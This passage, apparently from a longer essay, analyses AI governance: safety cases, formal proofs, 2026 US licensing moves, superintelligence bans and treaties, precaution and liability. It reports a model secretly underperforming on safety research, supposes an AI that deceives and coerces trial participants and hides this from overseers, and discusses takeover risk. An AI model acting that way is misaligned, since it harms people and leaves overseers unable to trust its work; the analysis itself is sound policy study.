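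Applicants may also write a safety case for something they already believe is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that people had treated the safety case as paperwork because the aircraft had flown for over thirty years, and that they had left more than 40 percent of the listed hazards open. An AI regulator would need reviewers who benefit from finding flaws, but most people able to find them now work for the developers.

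### Calculation in place of trial

People may be able to calculate whether a failure will happen even when nobody can test for it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion could make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The fusion would release more heat, which would fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Colleagues on the American bomb project calculated that this would not happen, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

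Teller and two others wrote up the full argument in 1946. They reasoned that the fire could spread only if fusing nitrogen released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. They had no good measurement of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate near the highest that seemed physically possible. Even at that rate, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They still called for further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

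*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) contrasts this with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They believed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel, would do nothing. Instead it produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, which greatly increased the yield. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation, and the number of deaths is still disputed. More careful arithmetic would not have helped the designers, because they had left out a reaction.

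Whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere was easier to settle, in one respect, than the yield of Castle Bravo. The physicists only had to show that the air would lose more energy than it released, and they could replace an unknown number with a pessimistic one. Castle Bravo's designers needed a complete list of what would contribute to the explosion. A safety calculation for AI ought to resemble the ignition calculation, with some quantity that stays within a safe limit even under pessimistic assumptions. Nobody has a law connecting possible candidates, such as compute or task length, to a model's goals in the way that physics connects temperature to radiation.

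### The chance that the argument is wrong

Experts who calculate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely may have made a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which they wrote partly in response to fears that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

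P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The experts' calculation gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The example by Bishop and colleagues has the same form. Regulators were 99 percent sure of an engineer's argument, and nearly all the risk came from the possibility that the argument was unsound.

A regulator can use the formula in reverse to calculate how reliable a safety case must be. Suppose the law allows a risk of one in 10,000 for each training run and a developer has calculated one in a billion, but the regulator thinks a flawed case would leave a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of a flaw must then be at most 0.0001 / 0.05, or one in 500. At least 499 of every 500 cases that reviewers approved would have to be sound. Reviewers could not demonstrate this accuracy with a track record, because nobody would survive the failures that exposed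 their mistakes.

A second argument for safety helps if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Besides their theory, defenders of the particle collider could point out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the stars at higher energies for billions of years, so similar collisions had already happened naturally many times. There is no comparable natural evidence for misaligned AI systems.

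The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), which is usually a guess. A flawed safety argument doesn't mean the catastrophe will happen. The collider would have been just as harmless if its defenders had made an error in their calculations. Someone determined to block a project could choose a high value for this term, and nobody could easily prove it wrong.

### What a formal proof can establish

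Having a computer check a mathematical proof greatly reduces the chance of an error in the reasoning. A proof also avoids endless hours of testing because it covers every case at once. Until recently, such proofs took experts years to write, but AI has greatly reduced the work.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs for 123 widely used software libraries. Programmers normally look for crashes in such libraries by *fuzzing*, or feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers first turned the fuzz tests' checks into precise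 statements, such as that the program never crashes on any input under 64 MB. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, and a separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. The project took a few weeks.

RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size, so no tester could have tried a noticeable fraction of them.

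The guarantees apply only to programs that do one thing at a time on a modelled processor, with a modelled version of the Linux operating system, and the libraries may have other kinds of bugs. A different project shows how such limits can matter. Ten AI agents wrote a compression program and proved it correct in the language Lean, according to kirancodes.me. Testers ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the program itself, but they did find two bugs in places the proofs did not cover (jmason.ie, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 2026).

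Proving that a program behaves correctly requires first defining correct behaviour, and Metz stresses in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. An Anthropic experiment shows how much this definition matters. Researchers gave old versions of programs containing 21 known bugs to Claude Mythos 5. In one method, the model reasoned step by step about whether the code was correct. It found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out what rule the code should follow, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

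Nobody can state the rule for alignment exactly. Programmers can define "does not crash" exactly because it depends only on the state of a computer. Proving that an AI "does not take control from people" would require a mathematical definition of human control and a model of the networks, companies and people that the AI could influence. The proof would then have to cover everything that the system's billions of learned numbers could make it do in that world. AI systems may soon be good enough at mathematics to prove such a statement if it is true, but someone has to write it down first. If an AI system wrote it, people would still have to judge whether it matched what they meant.

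Proofs can help with the other rows of the safety case. Engineers could prove that the software around a model gives it no route to the internet. They can also prove which model a company is using. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Checking a proof for roughly 1,000 tokens takes about 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), but producing it takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally. A regulator could use something like this to check that a company is serving the model the regulator approved. However, FlashProve's developers warn that their paper, formal proofs and code may not match exactly.

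### The American framework of 2026

The United States acquired something close to a licensing system without passing a law. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

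Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licence this way without a statute, and that courts would have blocked it. On 12 June the Commerce Department instead used its export powers to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, after reports that users could bypass the safeguards on one of them. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*, and Anthropic withdrew public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for permission to release the model widely.

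In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that together the steps create de facto licensing by letting the president decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. A company that has watched a competitor lose its product in 90 minutes is unlikely to treat a request as optional. By late June, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the administration, had reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

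The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In his Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. Leaks reported by Axios and cited in Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) suggest that the framework exempts open-source models and limits how a company's own employees can use a new model during the 30-day review. If so, it covers internal use, which most AI rules neglect.

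These events show that a government can stop a model within hours. But the framework does not require the developer to prove that a model is aligned, and it begins with the model's hacking ability, after the model has been built. Secrecy prevents developers from training a model to pass the test, but it also prevents them from preparing a safety case for the standard and independent scientists from pointing out the standard's mistakes. Conner also worries that a president could approve a friend's model and hold back a rival's, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with disclosure and court review.

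Kevin Hassett, who directs the president's National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. The comparison fits the burden of proof, since a drug company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, but it fits the evidence less well. Drug companies start with small trials and know roughly what to look for, because doctors have spent more than a century learning, for example, how medicines damage the liver and how to measure that damage. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can yet list the harms of frontier AI in this way, let alone attach probabilities to them.

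### When regulators overestimate the danger

Under a licensing system, regulators can also make the mistake of refusing something harmless. This is harder to notice than approving something harmful, because few people know what benefits they have lost. For example, coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, so where fear of meltdowns led a country to burn more coal, more people probably died as a result.

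Carpenter and colleagues propose a method for reducing both kinds of error. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Separating the teams prevents the writers from judging how likely their own stories are. American terrorism insurers already do something similar. In one exercise, the government asked them to price a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The method can reveal dangers that nobody had considered. It can also show that a frightening story is implausible, because the underwriters must ask whether each step would really happen.

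The approach seems promising for cyberattacks and frauds, where insurers can compare their estimates with later claims. They can't check their estimates for an AI takeover this way, because they will never see a claim for one. Still, regulators could use such a team to question a vague fear before it blocks a project.

The formula for flawed safety arguments applies to alarming arguments as well. Suppose analysts present a scenario in which a certain model has a 20 percent chance of taking over. The regulator sees a 10 percent chance that their reasoning is sound, and would otherwise put the risk at one in 1,000. The overall risk is then

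0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.02

This is a tenth of what the analysts estimated, so the regulator has good reason not to repeat their number. But it is still 200 times the limit of one in 10,000 from the earlier example. Doubting the analysts lowers the estimate but provides nowhere near the evidence that a licence would require.

A wrongful refusal is usually easier to undo than a wrongful approval, since a regulator can approve the same model a year later. The delay still does harm. It may postpone medical discoveries and give a lead to developers in countries that did not wait. Lawmakers can reduce this harm by accepting the argument from weakness, that a system is too weak to be dangerous, wherever it holds. The developer of a medical chatbot would then never have to prove anything about the chatbot's goals.

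## Prohibiting systems that nobody can show to be safe

A licensing authority that insisted on good evidence of alignment would currently have to refuse every system with critical capability. A legislature can reach the same result more directly by prohibiting such systems. A prohibition is easier to write in one respect, because lawmakers only have to recognise and stop attempts to build a forbidden system, without knowing how to build a safe one or whether that is possible.

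Under a ban, most of the difficulty lies in enforcement rather than science. A ban would work whether or not alignment is possible, provided that everyone able to break it either obeys or gets caught in time. Governments already have tools for catching violators, such as customs checks, inspections and spies, and none of these requires a theory of how trained systems generalise. Lawmakers would still need some science to decide where the ban should start and when it should end.

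A ban on systems that nobody can show to be safe would be necessary even if one company solved alignment, because other developers might ignore the solution or apply it incorrectly, and someone would have to stop them.

### From a one-sentence appeal to a draft treaty

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety. The statement is one sentence long, so it leaves open what counts as superintelligence, who would enforce the ban and how anyone would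 measure a consensus.

Four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) tried to fill in those details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which drafts a treaty for a coalition of states led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. These limits are low enough that nobody could legally retrain DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, though people could go on using it. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, and setting the limits too high would be far worse than setting them too low.

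Since the parties would not trust one another, they would verify compliance by monitoring AI chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers. Governments would look for existing chips through supply records, power consumption, inspections and intelligence work, and they would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, advanced Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

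A rough calculation shows what a hidden cluster of that size could do. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, the time needed to reach the strict limit is

10^24 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds

or about two years. The cluster would reach the lower limit of 10^22 in about a week. So a small group could easily evade the approval requirement, but it would need many clusters or a lot of patience to carry out a forbidden run.

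The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because developers could otherwise get forbidden abilities out of permitted amounts of computation. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. If a country openly built superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. The restrictions would last, possibly for decades, until alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and agreed that their methods worked.

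### A bill in Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the ban covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. The pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that a new secretary for AI would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one.

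The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Outsiders could easily check both conditions, but neither depends on anyone learning more about alignment, and the department could meet both even if its rules were poor. Forbidding all modifications is also odd, since developers often fix a dangerous fault by training the model further.

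Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, developers would submit plans before development and need approval before public deployment. That approval could come too late if a system is already dangerous inside the company. The sponsors tried to address this by also banning "precursor" characteristics, such as the capacity to deceive people or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, that ban could cover models already in use, since GPT-6 Astra has secretly done worse safety research than it could.

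Neither the House nor the Senate version has left committee, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the proposal as unlikely to pass. In March, Sanders had proposed a blunter measure, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors can detect a building site much more easily than deception in a model, but companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

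### What the American and Chinese leaders agreed

An American ban would do little by itself. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in autumn 2026. In Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

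Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that this had nothing to do with the two countries' competition. China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times judged in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that the talks produced no major breakthrough.

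The leaders announced no limit on training and no inspections. An incident channel helps with failures that both governments survive, and the military agreement covers how armies use AI, not what companies train. The heads of the AI companies have not asked for a ban either. Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that he wanted common testing standards, better verification and reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He wrote in his essay calling for slower progress that pacing "does not mean halting model training", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

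Some of what a treaty would need may develop anyway. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. To enforce such limits, officials must find out where the chips are and who uses them. The limits are meant to keep the US ahead of China, but inspectors would need the same information to verify a halt. Scher and colleagues also suggest building up to their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. The new dialogue could be a modest first step.

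### Sunstein and the precautionary principle

People who want to forbid a technology before anyone has proved it harmful often appeal to the *precautionary principle*. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a mild version, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures just because scientists are not fully certain. This version allows a ban on superintelligence without requiring one. Scientists and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, wrote a stronger version in 1998, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It comes close to what Wildavsky called trial without error.

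The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. If a government withholds a new drug until no doubts about its safety remain, it protects some patients from side effects, but others die without the drug. A principle against doing anything that might cause serious harm therefore forbids both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems helpful only because people notice some dangers, especially new and vivid ones, and overlook others. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but banning it might let millions of people die of diseases it could have cured, or leave the technology to a less careful government.

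In that book and in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein defended narrower precautionary principles. If a harm cannot be undone, people should be willing to pay something extra to keep their options open while they learn more. If a catastrophe is possible but nobody can assign it a probability, regulators may reasonably choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule economists call *maximin*. Sunstein attached conditions to this rule because it could otherwise lead people to make ruinous sacrifices to avoid far-fetched dangers. The danger must be plausible, and regulators must consider the cost of the precaution and whether it creates catastrophic risks of its own.

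An AI takeover would be irreversible and catastrophic. Experts disagree about how probable it is, but many find it plausible enough to worry about. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Sunstein's last condition is harder to meet. If enforcing a ban led to a war between nuclear powers, the ban's worst outcome would also be terrible, and maximin would no longer clearly favour the ban.

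### What a year of waiting is worth

Sunstein's point about keeping options open can be turned into a simple calculation. Let r0 be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers build it now, and r1 the chance if they build it a year later. About 8 billion people are alive, and roughly 60 million die each year. Suppose that superintelligence, if it went well, would prevent a tenth of those deaths. If we count only people alive today, and count every life equally, a year's delay is worth its cost when

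(r0 − r1) × 8 billion > 6 million

which means that the delay must reduce the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent all deaths, each year of delay would cost 60 million lives, and the risk would have to fall by more than 0.75 points. Anyone who also cares about people not yet born would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction, because extinction would prevent their lives too.

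The case for waiting depends less on the size of the risk than on how much research would reduce it. If the risk is 50 percent and a year of research would not reduce it, there is no reason to wait a year, though there may be a good reason never to build the system. If the risk is 2 percent and research would halve it, waiting is clearly worthwhile.

Governments would have to decide every year whether to renew the ban. Suppose the risk starts at 10 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The ban is then worth renewing for 25 years if superintelligence would prevent a tenth of all deaths, but for only three years if it would prevent all of them.

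So far, the example assumes that everyone obeys. Now suppose there is a probability d that somebody breaks the ban during the year and builds the system in a hurry, with a 15 percent chance of killing everyone instead of 10. If a year of open research would reduce the risk by g points, the expected reduction in points is

(1 − d) × g − d × 5

The table shows how high d can be before a year's delay does more harm than good.

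| Reduction in risk from a year of research (g) | If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of deaths | If it would prevent all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.5% | Delay is never worthwhile |
| 1 point | 15% | 4% |
| 3 points | 37% | 28% |

The risk figures are invented, but other figures would show the same pattern. A ban helps a lot if researchers learn quickly while it lasts and few people can evade it, but it can do harm if researchers learn little and evasion is easy. How quickly researchers learn and how easily people can evade the ban depend partly on how lawmakers design it.

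### The benefits people would give up

The example may overstate the harm of waiting, because people would keep much of what AI already offers. The MIRI draft allows the use of existing models and exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. People would lose the benefits of general systems stronger than today's, and nobody knows how soon those would cure anything. The delay would still be a loss for people who are ill now. Scher and colleagues accept this and say that their agreement would give up useful abilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead.

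### Why some bans hold and others leak

A ban also gives an advantage to whoever breaks it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built bombs, and North Korea signed, left and built them too. The treaty is still a success, because there would probably be more nuclear states without it. But a ban on superintelligence could fail completely if four countries built it anyway.

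The Biological Weapons Convention was violated much more seriously. It took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. The Soviet Union had helped to write it, but secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, partly because Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were also cheating. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The programme had stayed hidden for years because a biological weapons laboratory looks much like an ordinary one.

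A 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people has held much better. Scher and colleagues cite it as an example of governments preventing a dangerous new technology. But armies gave up little, since they could still use lasers to aim weapons and measure distances. A controllable superintelligence, by contrast, would be among the most valuable things anyone could own.

Unlike a nuclear bomb, which its builder controls, a misaligned superintelligence would endanger the government that built it along with everyone else. Leaders who believed this would have little reason to cheat on a ban, but those who thought they could control the system would have a strong reason to. A ban therefore depends partly on what leaders believe about alignment. The campaigner Connor Leahy told a Canadian parliamentary committee that openly acknowledging the risks is a first step towards stigmatising work on such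 systems, according to openparliament.ca. Stigma could also discourage such work inside companies, because most researchers want to publish their work and keep a good reputation.

Verification gets harder as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of control, inspectors would have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters just as fast. The limit would fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years, and ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous systems. Efficiency can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

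This is why the MIRI draft restricts research, but those restrictions already look dated. Inspectors can interview a few thousand scientists, but AI models now do a growing share of the research. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that their proposed measures would not be invasive enough once a model could substantially automate AI development, because governments would then have to control how people use that model as well as how developers train new ones. Anthropic has since said that it has met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A treaty that let people use current models to improve training methods would therefore probably soon fail to restrain AI progress.

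### Who controls the inspectors

A government that can locate every large cluster of chips and question researchers about their work could abuse that power, and a ban lasting decades would give it plenty of time to do so. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is more dangerous, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting the inspectors' powers, putting several countries in charge and making inspections transparent.

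The reply is reasonable, but the two dangers are hard to compare. One to ten people would gain that control only if someone built superintelligence and aligned it, whereas the inspectors would get their powers as soon as the ban began. The case for a ban rests mainly on the danger that nobody would control the system.

### Research during a ban

A ban might also prevent the research needed to lift it. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little because the models were too weak, and a ban that took effect today might look equally premature in a few years. Researchers could still study existing models, test how well auditors detect planted faults and work on theory. But the inspectors in the MIRI draft would restrict medium-sized training runs to approved methods. A new way of training a model to be honest is a new training method, so alignment researchers would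 need permission to try their ideas. If permission came slowly, g in the example would shrink and the case for waiting would weaken.

Some people hope to avoid this with a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this would be an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems might not be able to solve the problem, and those that could might be misaligned. Whoever had to decide whether to trust their answer would have much the same trouble as a regulator reading a developer's safety case.

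### What evidence could end a ban

In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, most of the work resumed under strict containment, and the US National Institutes of Health issued rules the next year. To test one of the fears, researchers in a maximum-containment laboratory then put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. Hardly any of the mice became infected, and the government relaxed its rules over the following years.

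The voluntary pause held partly because it was short and few laboratories could do the experiments. It ended well because researchers could run the feared experiment on a small scale. If all the mice had become infected, the laboratory would have contained the damage and researchers would have learned from the result. Nobody can do the same with a system that might take over, because the danger comes from its ability to defeat containment.

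This is a problem for both conditions that MIRI's researchers set for alignment research. Any record of solved problems, and most of the evidence behind any consensus, would come from systems too weak to take over. Scientists would still have to believe that the methods carry over to stronger systems. The best justification would be a theory with a long record of correct predictions about new models. But in the story by Yudkowsky and Soares, Newton's mechanics passed a thousand such tests and would still have failed on the flight that mattered.

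Governments could also lift a ban gradually. If they doubled the limit once a year, it would rise from 10^24 to 10^27 operations in about ten years, and they could stop whenever auditors failed to find planted faults. This would give researchers far more time than they have now, as long as the restrictions on better training methods held. But one of the doublings would eventually lead to the first system able to take over, and nobody could tell from the earlier ones which it would be.

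Someone would therefore have to end the ban while some doubt remained. The Statement on Superintelligence recognises that this is partly a political decision, since it requires public support, which shows whether people accept the risk but not how large it is. Sanders and Casar set no condition for ending their ban on superintelligence, so a later Congress would have to repeal it. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to decide before the science is ready. If leaders suspect that a secret project is close to succeeding, they may have to choose between keeping a failing ban and building superintelligence themselves.

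## Liability and penalties after harm

Licences and bans require officials to decide in advance what developers may build. Liability leaves that decision to developers and makes them pay for any harm that follows. This is attractive for a technology that nobody knows how to make safe, because lawmakers do not have to know what safe conduct is, and the company that will have to pay has a reason to find out.

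How much a court must know depends on the kind of liability. Under *negligence*, the usual rule, an injurer pays only if it took too little care, so the court has to work out how much care was enough. Under *strict liability*, the injurer pays however careful it was. American law already applies strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* The economist Steven Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that under strict liability a court only has to observe the harm. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to attempt fewer risky projects, whereas a company that meets the negligence standard pays nothing for any harm it still causes. This difference matters for AI because current American law does not count declining to build a system as a reasonable precaution, according to Weil's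 *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

### When liability beats regulation

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published 1984) names four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

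Developers know their models better than any agency does, which is a reason to favour liability, but the threat of damages helps only if they can find out in time how to keep those models aligned. Liability is also usually cheaper to administer, because courts act only after harm while inspectors must visit everyone. But there are so few frontier developers that inspecting them all would be fairly cheap.

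The other two conditions count heavily against liability for an AI catastrophe. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell considers a company that spends x on care and then has a probability p(x) of causing an accident. The accident does harm h, the company has assets y, and victims sue with probability q. Society wants to minimise x + p(x) × h, but the company minimises

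x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Once the harm exceeds everything the company owns, further harm costs it nothing.

Suppose a precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the company has $100 billion, and victims are certain to sue. The table shows how much the precaution is worth.

| Harm if the accident happens | Worth to society | Worth to the company |
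|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $500 million |

Society would want a company to spend $1 billion on a precaution against a trillion-dollar accident, but the company would do better financially to skip it.

If no court survives, q is zero and liability gives the company no reason to take care. Its executives would still fear for their own lives, but that fear doesn't depend on the law, and executives who think the danger is negligible would not change course. Shavell found that adding liability to regulation does no good when q or y is low enough.

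Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, estimated in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company. A bill of that size would not bankrupt Alphabet or Microsoft, but he thought it would probably bankrupt many AI start-ups. His figures date from mid-2025, and the leading companies have grown a great deal since, but none of them could pay for a catastrophe costing many trillions of dollars.

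A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make rival developers jointly pay whatever the responsible company could not, with riskier companies paying larger shares. Each developer would then have a reason to worry about the risks the others take. But when a reader suggested dividing liability among several parties, Weil answered that this would raise the largest harm they could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

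### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil wants courts to make AI companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe that could leave no one to sue. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its overseers. The participants fall ill and sue. The system was misaligned, and it could have done far more harm if it had waited for a bigger opportunity. Weil would therefore add *punitive damages*, awarded on top of compensation, to charge the company for the risk it imposed on everyone else.

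He gives a formula for each victim's share, S, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, which is their probability times the harm they would cause. CP is the harm to this victim, and CT is the harm to all victims who can be compensated. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the chance of a catastrophe, EP is 1, but if they cut the chance of a catastrophe by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

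In Weil's example, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. N is then $2 billion. If all the injuries are equally tied to the catastrophic risk, each victim receives

$2 billion × 1/100 × 1 = $20 million

in addition to compensation. Now suppose that deception caused half of the injuries, with an EP of 1, and ordinary dosing errors caused the rest, with an EP of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so victims of the deception would get about $33 million each and the others about $7 million.

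American courts would not currently award such sums. They reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and they dislike punitive awards that are many times the compensation. Here the ratio would be 200 to 1. They have also never based an award on a disaster that did not happen. Weil wants legislatures to change these rules in advance, because companies are careful when they expect to pay. Lawmakers have recently moved the other way. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. California's legislators chose transparency over liability in SB 53.

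Some critics doubt that a jury can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury has at least seen the system fail. This advantage is limited because his formula counts only what a reasonable developer could have known beforehand, so jurors would have to avoid raising their estimate in hindsight. Others worry that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil answers that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise the benefits directly.

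### Whether smaller harms come first

The proposal assumes that a system capable of catastrophe will probably do some lesser harm first. Let w be the probability that it does and that the victims win in court. If the court awards N in total, the company expects to pay only w × N. To make it expect to pay N, the court must award N / w. (Weil calls CT the "expected" harm in one place and the harm actually done in another. The first reading gives N / w and the second gives N.)

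| Chance of a smaller case (w) | Total award needed when N is $2 billion |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion |
| 1% | $200 billion |
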